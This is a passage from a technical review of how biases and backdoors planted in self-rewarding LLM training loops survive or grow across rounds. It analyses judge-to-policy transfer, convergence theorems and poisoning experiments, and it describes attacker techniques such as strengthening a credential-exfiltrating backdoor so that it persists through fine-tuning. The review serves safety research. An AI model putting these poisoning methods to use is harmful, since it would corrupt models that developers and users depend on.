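GRPO has no such threshold, because every candidate's score affects the update. In Kim and Choi's runs, the part of the scores that depended on the animal was 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect, but it still reached the policy in many cases. Loops that keep only the best and worst candidates may need a larger bias, although nobody has compared the two directly.

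### Making the feature more common

A preference label does not record why the judge preferred a response. If answers that name a brand also tend to be longer, training may teach the model to write longer answers as well as to name the brand.

Kim and Choi give a more exact condition for when a judge's preference reaches the policy. Let $B$ be how strongly the policy prefers the judge's animal to the comparison animal. For a small GRPO update, the change in $B$ is approximately

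$$\Delta B \propto \sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$$

where $A(c)$ is the score of response $c$ relative to its group, and $k(c)$ measures how much more probable $c$ becomes when the weights move towards a stronger preference for that animal. The preference passes on if the judge's bias gives higher scores to responses with a high $k$. If the extra points fall on unrelated responses, training still changes the policy, but not in the judge's direction.

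This explains why the same bias can pass between some models but not others. When Kim and Choi used judges from the other model family, the animal still affected the scores in 45 of 46 combinations, but the judges favoured different strings. None of these combinations met their criterion for transfer, nor did any of 16 tests with larger judges. A self-rewarding loop is the most favourable case for the attacker because the judge and the policy are the same model.

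A brand name that appears openly in the answers should meet the condition more easily than an animal hidden in a list of numbers. A model that becomes more likely to name the brand also gives higher probability to answers that name it, so $k$ should be positive for those answers. This is an inference from the formula, because Kim and Choi studied only hidden preferences.

Magistrali and colleagues also used frozen judges that scored by log-probability, while most of the loops described so far use written verdicts. Their results for judges that answer in text were only preliminary.

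### From writing back to judging

The last step is the least certain, because it works only through the shared weights. Yuan and colleagues mapped their training data by similarity and found that the judging examples lay apart from both the instruction examples and the first round's preference data. Training on one type of text might therefore have little effect on the skill taught by the other. Judging still changed in their loop, but only slightly.

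Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested more directly whether a model that learns to write more predictably also comes to prefer predictable writing. They followed two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

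Training made the stories clearly more predictable but barely changed the judging. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7.0–9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr. When the prompt asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even 1 percentage point. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only ten prompts, but the upper bound on the increase was only about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

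Other judging habits changed more. When the models were asked which story was more creative, longer stories gained an advantage during training in both model families. OLMo-2's verdicts also came to depend more on the order of the stories, and the average disagreement between the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37. When the models were asked which story was better, OLMo-2 moved further towards shorter stories, while Zephyr moved towards longer ones. The link from writing to judging may therefore vary with the feature, the model and the wording of the judge prompt. None of these models trained on its own verdicts, so the study measured the effect of ordinary post-training on a judge, not the effect of a biased loop.

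*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) offers little support for another possible explanation, that judges prefer text resembling their own and so automatically give a higher score to any habit the policy acquires. Across ten judges that were not told who had written each text, the estimated bonus for their own writing was 0.181 points on average. Excluding two judges that were poor at telling good texts from bad ones reduced it to 0.003.

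When a loop uses the model's own log-probabilities as the reward, changing how likely the model is to write an answer also changes how it scores that answer. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the reward component shared by the paired judges correlated almost perfectly with the policy's own log-probability. This component pushed the policy towards its most typical outputs and made rare ones less likely. That pressure would work against a planted preference for a rare feature but could strengthen one for a common feature.

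### A two-variable model

A simple model shows how the links combine. It is an illustration with invented parameters, and nobody has fitted it to a real loop. Let $a$ be the policy's bias, meaning how much more readily it writes the feature than its clean twin, and let $b$ be the judge's bias in its scores. After each round,

$$a' = d\,a + g\,b \qquad\qquad b' = r\,b + c\,a$$

Here $d$ is the fraction of the policy's bias that survives a round by itself, and $r$ is the corresponding fraction for the judge's bias. The coefficient $g$, which covers the first three links, sets how much the judge's bias adds to the policy's, and $c$ sets how much the policy's bias adds to the judge's.

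When $d$ and $r$ are below 1 and neither $g$ nor $c$ is negative, the bias grows in the long run if

$$g\,c > (1-d)(1-r)$$

One unit of policy bias fades gradually, adding up to $1/(1-d)$ over all rounds. Each unit of that total adds $c$ to the judge's bias, and each addition also fades gradually, adding up to $c/(1-r)$. A fraction $g$ of the judge's total then passes back to the policy. The original unit therefore produces $gc/[(1-d)(1-r)]$ units of new policy bias, and the bias grows only if this exceeds 1.

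The threshold is $c = 0.125$ when $d = 0.9$, $r = 0.5$ and $g = 0.4$. The table shows one case below the threshold and one above it, both starting with a biased judge and an unbiased policy.

| Round | Policy bias, $c = 0.1$ | Judge bias, $c = 0.1$ | Policy bias, $c = 0.2$ | Judge bias, $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
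| 10 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.52 |

After two rounds, the number Yuan and colleagues ran, the policy's bias is the same for $c = 0.1$ and $c = 0.2$, and the judge seems to be recovering in both cases. But the biases of both policy and judge eventually grow with $c = 0.2$, doubling about every 15 rounds, and shrink with $c = 0.1$, halving about every 40. Someone who ran only a few rounds could easily mistake one case for the other.

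The judge can also recover completely while the policy stays biased. With $d = 1$, $r = 0.5$, $g = 0.4$ and $c = 0$, nothing erodes the policy's bias or feeds it back to the judge. The judge's bias halves every round, while the policy's rises through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 towards 0.8. Testing only the final judge would therefore reveal almost no bias, even though the policy's bias is close to its maximum.

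Freezing the judge corresponds to $r = 1$ and $c = 0$. If the frozen judge is biased, unlike the one in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the policy's bias rises towards 4 when $d = 0.9$ and $g = 0.4$, compared with a peak of 0.64 in the fading case.

The value of $d$ depends partly on which weights each round starts from. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that implanted traits could grow when each round of DPO continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. Their experiments had no judge, but Yuan and colleagues' loop also continues from the previous round's weights.

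### What the model leaves out

$g$ is constant in the model, but the exposure formula shows that the judge's influence depends on how common the feature is. Suppose $g$ is 0.4 when half of all responses have the feature and otherwise scales with the formula for four candidates. With $c = 0.2$ and the other values unchanged, the bias grows only if $g$ exceeds 0.25, which requires the feature to appear in roughly 18–82% of responses. Below that range, the planted bias fades unless the attacker can make the feature more common some other way. Above it, nearly all responses already have the feature.

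The sign of $g$ can change as well. Kim and Choi repeated their experiment with judges biased toward rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the last training step, six of twelve combinations showed a clear transfer, but in two of those six the policy had moved away from the judge's preference. A fixed positive $g$ cannot produce these reversals, which happened because the relation between the judge's scores and the policy's preference shifted during training.

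The model also leaves out chance and ordinary drift. Both policies in each of Kim and Choi's pairs changed for reasons unrelated to the animal, and this shared movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the bias, so a single run would not have revealed the effect. The model has no term for real quality, so it cannot represent a judge that stops rewarding a feature once that feature makes the answers bad. It also includes nothing outside the loop that pulls either bias back towards zero. A loop that trains the judge directly, as meta-rewarding does, would need a further term.

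### A trigger that never appears

The two-variable model describes a bias that acts in every round, but a bias that depends on a trigger in the prompt may not act during training at all. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the poisoned judge labels every pair exactly as it would have without the poisoning, so no pairs reward or correct the bias. Both $g$ and $c$ are then zero, and the bias persists unless ordinary training happens to erase it.

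Evidence on how a judging bias passes between rounds comes from backdoors in what a model writes. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three coding models. When a trigger comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent secret credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models on harmless coding tasks without the trigger, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

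| Model size (parameters) | Attack success after planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the one-point changes mean little. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, attack success on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues could not explain the increase.

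They do offer a partial explanation for the losses during fine-tuning. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the model's loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. After one small step of harmless training,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, $\eta$ is the step size, and $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the harmless loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, learning the harmless task weakens the backdoor even though the trigger never appears. That was the case in all three models. Survival also depended on how strong the backdoor was at the start. Among variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with similar gradient alignment, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning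 and the strongest up to 95%.

An attacker can use both factors. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoor further before releasing the model, to strengthen it and to align its gradient with that of harmless coding data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker needed only data similar to the developer's training data.

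How a backdoor is planted also affects whether it survives further training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of a simple trigger to zero on one small model and below 5% on another. With BadEdit, another planting method, the success rate stayed at 48–54%. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors that made a model write insecure code remained active through reinforcement learning for safety.

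These results suggest that when a bias is introduced into a self-rewarding loop affects whether it survives. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, a backdoor in the downloaded checkpoint must survive supervised fine-tuning on the seed data, the kind of training that caused most of the erasure in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. If a bias is planted in the seed data instead, the model learns it during that fine-tuning and afterwards goes through only rounds of DPO. It is unknown whether DPO preserves such a bias as well as Zhan and colleagues' reinforcement learning preserved their backdoor. Their backdoor also controlled a command that the model wrote, and a bias in how the model scores answers may fade at a different rate.

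A trigger that is absent at first may appear in later rounds. Suppose it appears in 1% of prompts, and 10% of the answers to those prompts have the favoured feature. With four candidate answers per prompt, a round of 4,000 prompts would then produce about 14 biased pairs. If the poisoned judge's bias always decides how it labels these pairs, they would all push the model towards the feature.

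## Whether theory says a loop forgets a bad start

In the two-variable model, a planted bias can grow or fade, depending on coefficients that nobody has measured. A theorem could settle the question without those measurements, at least for some loops. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to supply one, because it proves that the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially over the rounds. The paper presents this as a safeguard against a flawed starting model amplifying its own biases. If the result covered planted biases, a developer could remove them just by running more rounds.

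### The loop in the theorem

In this loop, the model never writes a verdict. Its only reward is a response's log-probability under the current model $\pi_t$:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

In each round, the model writes two responses to each of $n$ prompts. Training then adjusts the new model until $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios matches the difference between their rewards. Unlike ordinary DPO, this version uses the size of the reward difference.

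When the fit is perfect, the new model has a simple form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}}{Z_t(x)}$$

where $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them, so likely responses become likelier still. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening, and the newer proof builds on their framework. They note that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. Sharpening can still help, because a model's likelier answers are often its better ones. When Phi3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered problems from the MATH benchmark, its correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. An attacker who alters the starting model can break that link on chosen prompts.

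### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems measure the quality of the starting model by its *policy condition number*:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely response to prompt $x$. If that response has probability 0.5 on every prompt, $\kappa$ is 2, and if it has probability 0.01, $\kappa$ is 100. A high $\kappa$ means that the model spreads its probability over many responses.

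For a single update, there is at least one hard problem on which any self-rewarding method fails on at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$ of prompts, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. Failure means that the new model gives the favourite answer a probability of at most one half. As stated, the theorem refers to the new model's own favourite, but a model that always gave one fixed answer would pass that test without learning anything. The proof instead uses the *starting* model's favourite, so success there means agreeing with the starting model more firmly than before.

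The theorem for many rounds bounds how often the final model is unsure. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which it gives its own favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{1/\sqrt{c} \;+\; q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The starting model enters through $\kappa_0$, and that term shrinks exponentially as rounds accumulate. The $1/\sqrt{c}$ term stays the same however long the loop runs, and only more data per round reduces its effect.

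The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The ideal model for each round is among those that training can reach, and training finds the best fit to the round's data.
- Confidence in the favourite never falls below $c$, on any prompt or in any round, including before training starts.
- The favourite always leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$, so there are no ties.
- $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which makes the reward count for far more than staying close to the previous model.
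- Every round draws its prompts from the same distribution.

The assumption about $c$ already limits how bad the starting model can be. Because $c$ covers the starting model too, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so the term that fades is never larger than the term that remains, even after one round. The paper estimates that suppressing the starting model's influence takes about $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$ rounds, but under its own definitions this number is zero or negative.

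The bound is also too loose to be useful for long responses. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 90% at each of 200 steps, that exact response has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With 10,000 pairs per round and $\gamma\delta$ set to 1, the bound on the share of prompts is then at least 376 before constants, but a share can't exceed 1. Getting the bound below 1 would take more than 1.4 billion pairs per round, whereas Yuan and colleagues' first round had 3,964. The paper also proves a version for simplified models that score responses with a linear function of fixed features, and describes extending the guarantees to real transformers as an open problem.

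### From low confidence to a planted bias

To get from these results to the claim that a planted bias washes out, someone would have to accept four premises:

1. A planted bias is part of the bad start that $\kappa_0$ measures.
2. When $\kappa_0$ drops out of the bound, the bias drops out of the model.
3. A loop that has settled has settled on good judgments.
4. Results for log-probability rewards also hold for a judge that writes a score.

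A planted bias can leave $\kappa_0$ unchanged. If a prompt has two possible answers, an honest one and the one the attacker wants, a model that gives the honest answer probability 0.6 and the planted one 0.4 has a $\kappa_0$ of 1.67, and so does a model with these probabilities reversed. A strong backdoor that puts 0.95 on the planted answer lowers $\kappa_0$ to 1.05, which is an excellent start by this measure. The theorem shows that the effect of low initial confidence fades, but poisoning can make a model more confident.

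The starting model can still affect which answer wins, even though $\kappa_0$ disappears from the bound. The bound is the same whether the final model puts high probability on the honest answer or on the planted one. One step in the proof shows that, after an update, the new model gives the old model's most likely answer a probability above $1-\delta$ on all but a limited share of prompts. If $\delta$ is one half, that answer is also the new model's most likely answer on those prompts. On any prompt where this holds in every round, the loop ends with the answer it started with, whether or not that answer was planted.

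The premise about good judgments wrongly equates convergence with correctness. A loop converges when further rounds stop changing it, regardless of quality. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* states that the early rounds aim only at internal consistency, not at any external true preference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a tacit assumption that the most likely response is a useful one. Whether that holds for a clean model is an empirical question, and for a poisoned model it may be false wherever the attacker chose to make it so.

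### Two answers, squared in every round

With $\beta = 1$, each round of the exact update squares every probability and rescales them to sum to one. The table uses invented numbers to show how the planted answer's probability changes from four starting points.

| Round | Starts at 0.40 | Starts at 0.45 | Starts at 0.55 | Starts at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
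| 3 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 4 | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |

A planted answer takes over if it starts ahead of the honest one and disappears if it starts behind. The loop converges in all four cases, and the final model is equally confident whichever answer it settles on.

The size of the attack matters less than whether it changes which answer the model gives most often. If poisoning raises the planted answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the gap between the poisoned model and its clean twin grows from 0.10 to 0.92 in four rounds. If poisoning raises it from 0.20 to 0.40, twice as far, the gap rises to 0.25 after one round and then falls to 0.16 and 0.04. A tester who stopped after one round would see the bias growing in both cases.

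The theorem assumes a much stronger update than squaring. With 10,000 pairs, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.01, so an exact update would raise each probability to the 101st power. An answer that started at 0.60 would become almost certain in one round.

The example treats each answer as one exact string, but a bias usually concerns a feature that many responses share. Suppose ten differently worded answers name a brand, each with probability 0.07, and one answer without the brand has probability 0.30. The brand appears in 70% of responses, but the most likely single response lacks it. Squaring the probabilities cuts the brand's share to 35% after one round and 3% after two. A log-probability reward can therefore nearly remove a common feature by accident if the feature's probability is spread over enough different wordings.

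### Majority votes make the start permanent

A loop that rewards agreement on a final answer would favour the 70%. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse majority-vote training, which gives a reward of 1 to each response with the most common answer. Fully optimizing this reward in one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

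The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update raises its share. It concludes that the share approaches 1 and all other answers vanish. The formula for the final model includes the starting majority, so under these assumptions a planted answer that begins with a majority stays permanently. The theorem's geometric convergence rate applies only to fully optimized rounds. If each update merely raises the share, it could climb more slowly or level off below 1.

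In an experiment with no attacker, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 25 maths problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability per token, which is close to the reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* but corrects for length. They checked the model's default answer, the one it gives when it picks the most likely token at each step. This answer stayed right or stayed wrong throughout on 22 problems, changed from wrong to right on two, and changed from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct during training even though the default answer was wrong. These results fit the sharpening account well, but 25 problems and one small model are limited evidence.

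Majority answers can change in longer runs over many questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on majority-vote labels with training on true labels. The model trained on its own votes improved and then deteriorated rapidly, and its label accuracy kept falling before performance dropped sharply. Masking the wrong labels stabilized performance. On a fixed set of questions, label accuracy can fall only if majority answers change, so the theorem's stability assumption probably failed in these runs. A loop can therefore move away from its starting answers, though here it replaced right answers with wrong ones.

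### A judge that writes a score

None of these results carries over directly to a written judge, because a written judge can give its highest score to an answer that the policy rarely writes. Huang and colleagues call the log-probability reward "stylized" and say that self-rewards based on judging are harder to analyse. He and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues'.

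Suppose the planted answer starts at 0.40, as in the table, but a written judge gives it one point more than the honest answer. With $\beta = 1$ and a full update, its odds are multiplied by $e$ in each round, and its share rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. Under the log-probability reward, the same answer fell to 0.04 in three rounds. Even if the judge's bonus halves after each round, the planted answer still climbs towards 0.83, much as the policy in the two-variable model stayed biased after its judge had recovered. A written judge can also counter a bias by marking down a habit that the policy strongly favours, whereas a log-probability reward always gives the highest score to the most likely response.

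There is a theorem in which the starting model really is forgotten. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a linear regression that repeatedly generates data from its current estimate and refits itself to them. Between these steps, a fixed outside verifier throws away data points that lie too far from what it believes. Let $\theta_c$ be the centre of the verifier's beliefs, and let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the estimate after $k$ rounds. Then for some constant $\rho$ below 1,

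$$D_k \;\le\; \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

If the number of accepted data points grows without limit, the noise vanishes and the estimate converges to $\theta_c$ from any start, whether or not $\theta_c$ is the true value. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the estimate settled on the verifier's centre rather than the true value, and it got there faster when the verifier was stricter. According to Yi and colleagues, a mildly biased verifier can improve the estimate at first, before the gains stall or reverse. Early improvement is therefore poor evidence that a judge is unbiased.

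Their language experiment selected a small model's news summaries by comparing them with reference summaries, so it does not test a biased judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) comes closer to an attack. It retrained an image generator on its own outputs while an attacker tampered with the selection. Adding a limited amount of real data shifted the outputs towards the real distribution but did not defend against the tampering.

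The regression result suggests that, in a loop with a frozen, poisoned judge, the policy would lose its honest start and acquire the judge's bias. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge also changes, so the verifier's centre moves. If it moved all the way to the current estimate after every round, the verifier would no longer pull the estimate towards any particular value, and the proof that the start fades would not apply.

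## Experiments that implant a tendency and follow it over rounds

The proofs don't cover a judge that writes scores and changes every round, so only an experiment can show what happens to a bias planted in one. A direct test would plant a bias in the judge of a self-rewarding or meta-rewarding loop, run it alongside an identical loop without the bias for many rounds, and measure the policy and the judge separately after each round. Searches of arXiv up to October 2026 found no such test, though someone may have reported one elsewhere.

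The two closest studies measure what happens to a planted habit in the policy ($a$ in the two-variable model), but not the bias of a judge that shares the policy's weights ($b$). Roe and colleagues planted personality traits in language models and followed them for up to 20 rounds, with no judge choosing between responses. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a habit in a policy and followed it for five rounds, but their judge was a separate model without the bias.

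### Seven traits copied from model to model

The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism (which Roe and colleagues call "lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, here meaning reckless financial advice. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed one trait, had that model write training data for the next model, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts, such as "When is the best time to start a new project?", from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

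A trait counted as growing if its score in any round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seeded model's, a margin chosen to stay above the noise in the scoring. Because the rule uses the highest later score, it also counts a trait that jumps in round four and then fades. A trait that starts above 85 cannot meet the threshold.

With supervised fine-tuning on chat models, each round normally restarted from the original model, so the trait could carry over only through the text. It mostly persisted or faded, and the few cases of growth depended on the exact amount of data. The "lucky" trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per round, but with 26 seed examples it had almost disappeared by round six. Larger datasets made the results steadier but didn't produce growth. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per round, the bliss score stayed about level, and in some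 runs the trait lasted 20 rounds.

Most cases of growth did not recur when Roe and colleagues reran them with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the same seeded model, but in only one of 170 that retrained the seeded model as well. Failed seeding partly explains the low rate after retraining. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it above 80. A retrained model could therefore easily fail to pick up the trait, leaving nothing to grow. Recurrence also varied by trait when the seeded model was unchanged, with hopelessness growing again in 20 of 30 reruns and "lucky" in none of 20.

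Another set of experiments replaced chat answers with free-form documents, to imitate pretraining on web text that earlier models had written. Four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials (five with bliss, five with pessimism about NVIDIA and two with misalignment). On Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew in some runs with 30 documents per round, but persisted or faded with 50 per round.

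In these experiments, the habit usually stayed level or faded when nothing selected for it, and more rounds alone did not strengthen it. Imitation training has no chosen and rejected responses, so the results don't show what a biased judge would do.

### Preference training made traits grow

Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 100 preference pairs whose chosen responses showed the trait. In each later round, the current model wrote the chosen responses, the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the current weights. Nobody compared the responses; the labels were fixed to simulate users who always prefer the newest model.

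The "lucky" and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little. In the main "lucky" experiment, the trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round, and in some runs it became extreme. These rounds were small compared with the first round of Yuan and colleagues' loop, which had 3,964 pairs. However, misalignment, the trait that most resembles a harmful bias, grew least, so "reliable" growth under DPO describes changes of tone better than bad advice.

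After seeding, early models scored about the same as the original model for "lucky" and bliss, and the scores rose only in later rounds. Testing the seeded model with the same 12 prompts would have revealed little, even though it already had enough of the trait for training to strengthen.

As a trait grew stronger, the text usually got worse. Under supervised fine-tuning, the "lucky" model approached the maximum trait score, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. Sycophantic models, however, stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

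Under DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, but in the examples Roe and colleagues examined, sentences became much shorter by round four and the style grew repetitive. They also estimated how many plausible next tokens the model had to choose from at each step. This number rose as the trait grew, so the model was finding varied ways to express the trait rather than repeating one phrase. The number fell sharply in three runs, all with large datasets and weak penalties for moving away from the reference model, and those runs also became much less coherent.

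This damage might limit the tendency's growth in a self-rewarding loop, because a judge that still favored clear answers could reject the damaged text. Roe and colleagues' labels were fixed, so they could not have this effect. The fixed labels also leave open whether a sycophantic model would score sycophantic answers higher, the link that a planted judging bias depends on.

### Continuing or restarting

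When each round of DPO restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared, although the pairs still came from the previous round's model and the original one. Scores for "lucky" and misanthropy did not rise significantly above the original model's, with one exception. With a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the score did rise, but it stopped rising after the second round.

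An invented example shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose 5% of the original model's responses have a trait, and one round of DPO multiplies the odds of the trait by $e$, about 2.7. If every round continues from the last, the multiplications accumulate, and the trait reaches 89% of responses after five rounds. If every round restarts from the original model, only the latest multiplication counts, and the trait stays at about 13% no matter how many rounds are run.

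A restarted model could still gain a little more in its second round than in its first, because chosen responses that show more of the trait strengthen the training signal. That would fit the exception, but Roe and colleagues did not test this.

Carrying the weights over between rounds was not enough to make a trait grow reliably. Roe and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own documents without restarting, and the trait did not grow. With supervised fine-tuning on hopelessness, continuing from the previous round's weights slightly changed which runs showed growth but not the overall pattern. The trait grew reliably only when the weights carried over and each round also trained the model towards responses with more of it and away from responses with less.

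A self-rewarding loop like Yuan and colleagues' carries its weights over from one round to the next, but it does not guarantee that difference between the responses in a pair, because the same model writes both.

All the DPO results come from one 4-billion-parameter model. The experiments also used single-turn prompts and one automated scorer, so the size of the effect in a large commercial training run could be quite different.

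### A keyword tied to good answers

Hahm and colleagues tested a tendency that spreads because it accompanies good answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini write helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI", and poor, harmful answers that never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write both kinds about equally often when the prompt contained the trigger phrase "can you". The resulting policy mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of responses to prompts with the trigger and 11.8% of those without it.

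This policy generated four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. The keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 41.21% of the pairs, and only in the rejected response in 0.12%.

When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the keyword itself. People also tended to choose the policy's answers that contained the keyword. In a survey of 20 people covering 993 usable prompts, only the best response had the keyword in 36.05% of cases, and only the worst had it in 1.31%.

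Hahm and colleagues trained the policy on these preferences with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy to score higher on a reward model. On 500 test prompts, the share of responses containing the keyword rose from 0.194 to about 1.0 with both methods. Response quality, as judged by GPT-4.1 against the starting policy, also improved, so tracking quality alone would not have revealed the increase in keyword use.

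The habit also seems to have spread to prompts without the trigger. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the source dataset contain the trigger phrase, "can you", so if the test prompts are typical of that dataset, a keyword rate near 1.0 must include many prompts that lack it. A conditional tendency can therefore become general as it grows, at least if it already appears occasionally without its trigger, as this one did.

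### How the reward model acquired the bias

The reward model for PPO learned from GPT-4.1's rankings, but it favored the keyword that GPT-4.1 disfavored. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. So many of the winning responses mentioned "AI" that the reward model could not separate the keyword from the quality that made those responses win.

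The DPO-trained policy's log-ratio, which stands in for the reward in DPO, favored the keyword in 74.4% of the same kind of pairs. This is some of the best available evidence that a tendency in the policy can become a bias in scoring.

The experiment by Hahm and colleagues applies most naturally to loops that use log-probabilities as the reward, although those loops use the probability itself rather than its ratio to a reference. The experiment did not ask the trained policy to write verdicts, so the policy might have kept writing "AI" without scoring other answers higher for including it.

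A feature can spread even if the scorer penalizes it. Hahm and colleagues used four public reward models to pick the best of up to 16 responses from the original policy. In matched pairs, these models scored the keyword version higher only 12.9–30.3% of the time. The keyword still became more common among the selected responses as the number of candidates increased, because the policy's answers with the keyword were better than those without it.

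The same could happen in a self-rewarding loop with an unaltered judge. An attacker could put a feature in good seed answers and leave it out of poor ones, so that the judge selects the feature when it scores the good answers higher. The spread of a feature over rounds therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a *judging* bias.

The effect stopped when the keyword was no longer linked to answer quality. Hahm and colleagues built one policy whose keyword answers were only slightly better than its other answers, and another whose keyword answers were about as good as the rest. The table shows the results when a reward model, trained on each policy's own preference pairs, selected the best of 16 responses.

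| Link between keyword and quality | Pairs with the keyword only in the chosen response | Pairs with the keyword only in the rejected response | Effect of selection on the keyword rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (main experiment) | 41.21% | 0.12% | rose from 20% to 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | rose from 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | did not rise |

The rate roughly tripled even with the weak link, so a feature doesn't have to improve answers much to become more common. But Hahm and colleagues ran this control only by selecting among responses, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The result therefore supports the explanation for the growth under PPO and DPO but doesn't test it in training.

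Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a poisoned judge. They trained reward models on the biased pairs, then used those reward models to train two clean models. The clean models' keyword answers were no better than their other answers. By the checkpoint with the best quality, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

A biased scorer alone pushed a clean policy toward the bias. The effect was much weaker than in the main experiment, although the two are hard to compare because the models and stopping points differ. The scorers also stayed fixed while the policies trained, whereas a self-rewarding judge changes as the policy trains.

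### Five rounds of new labels

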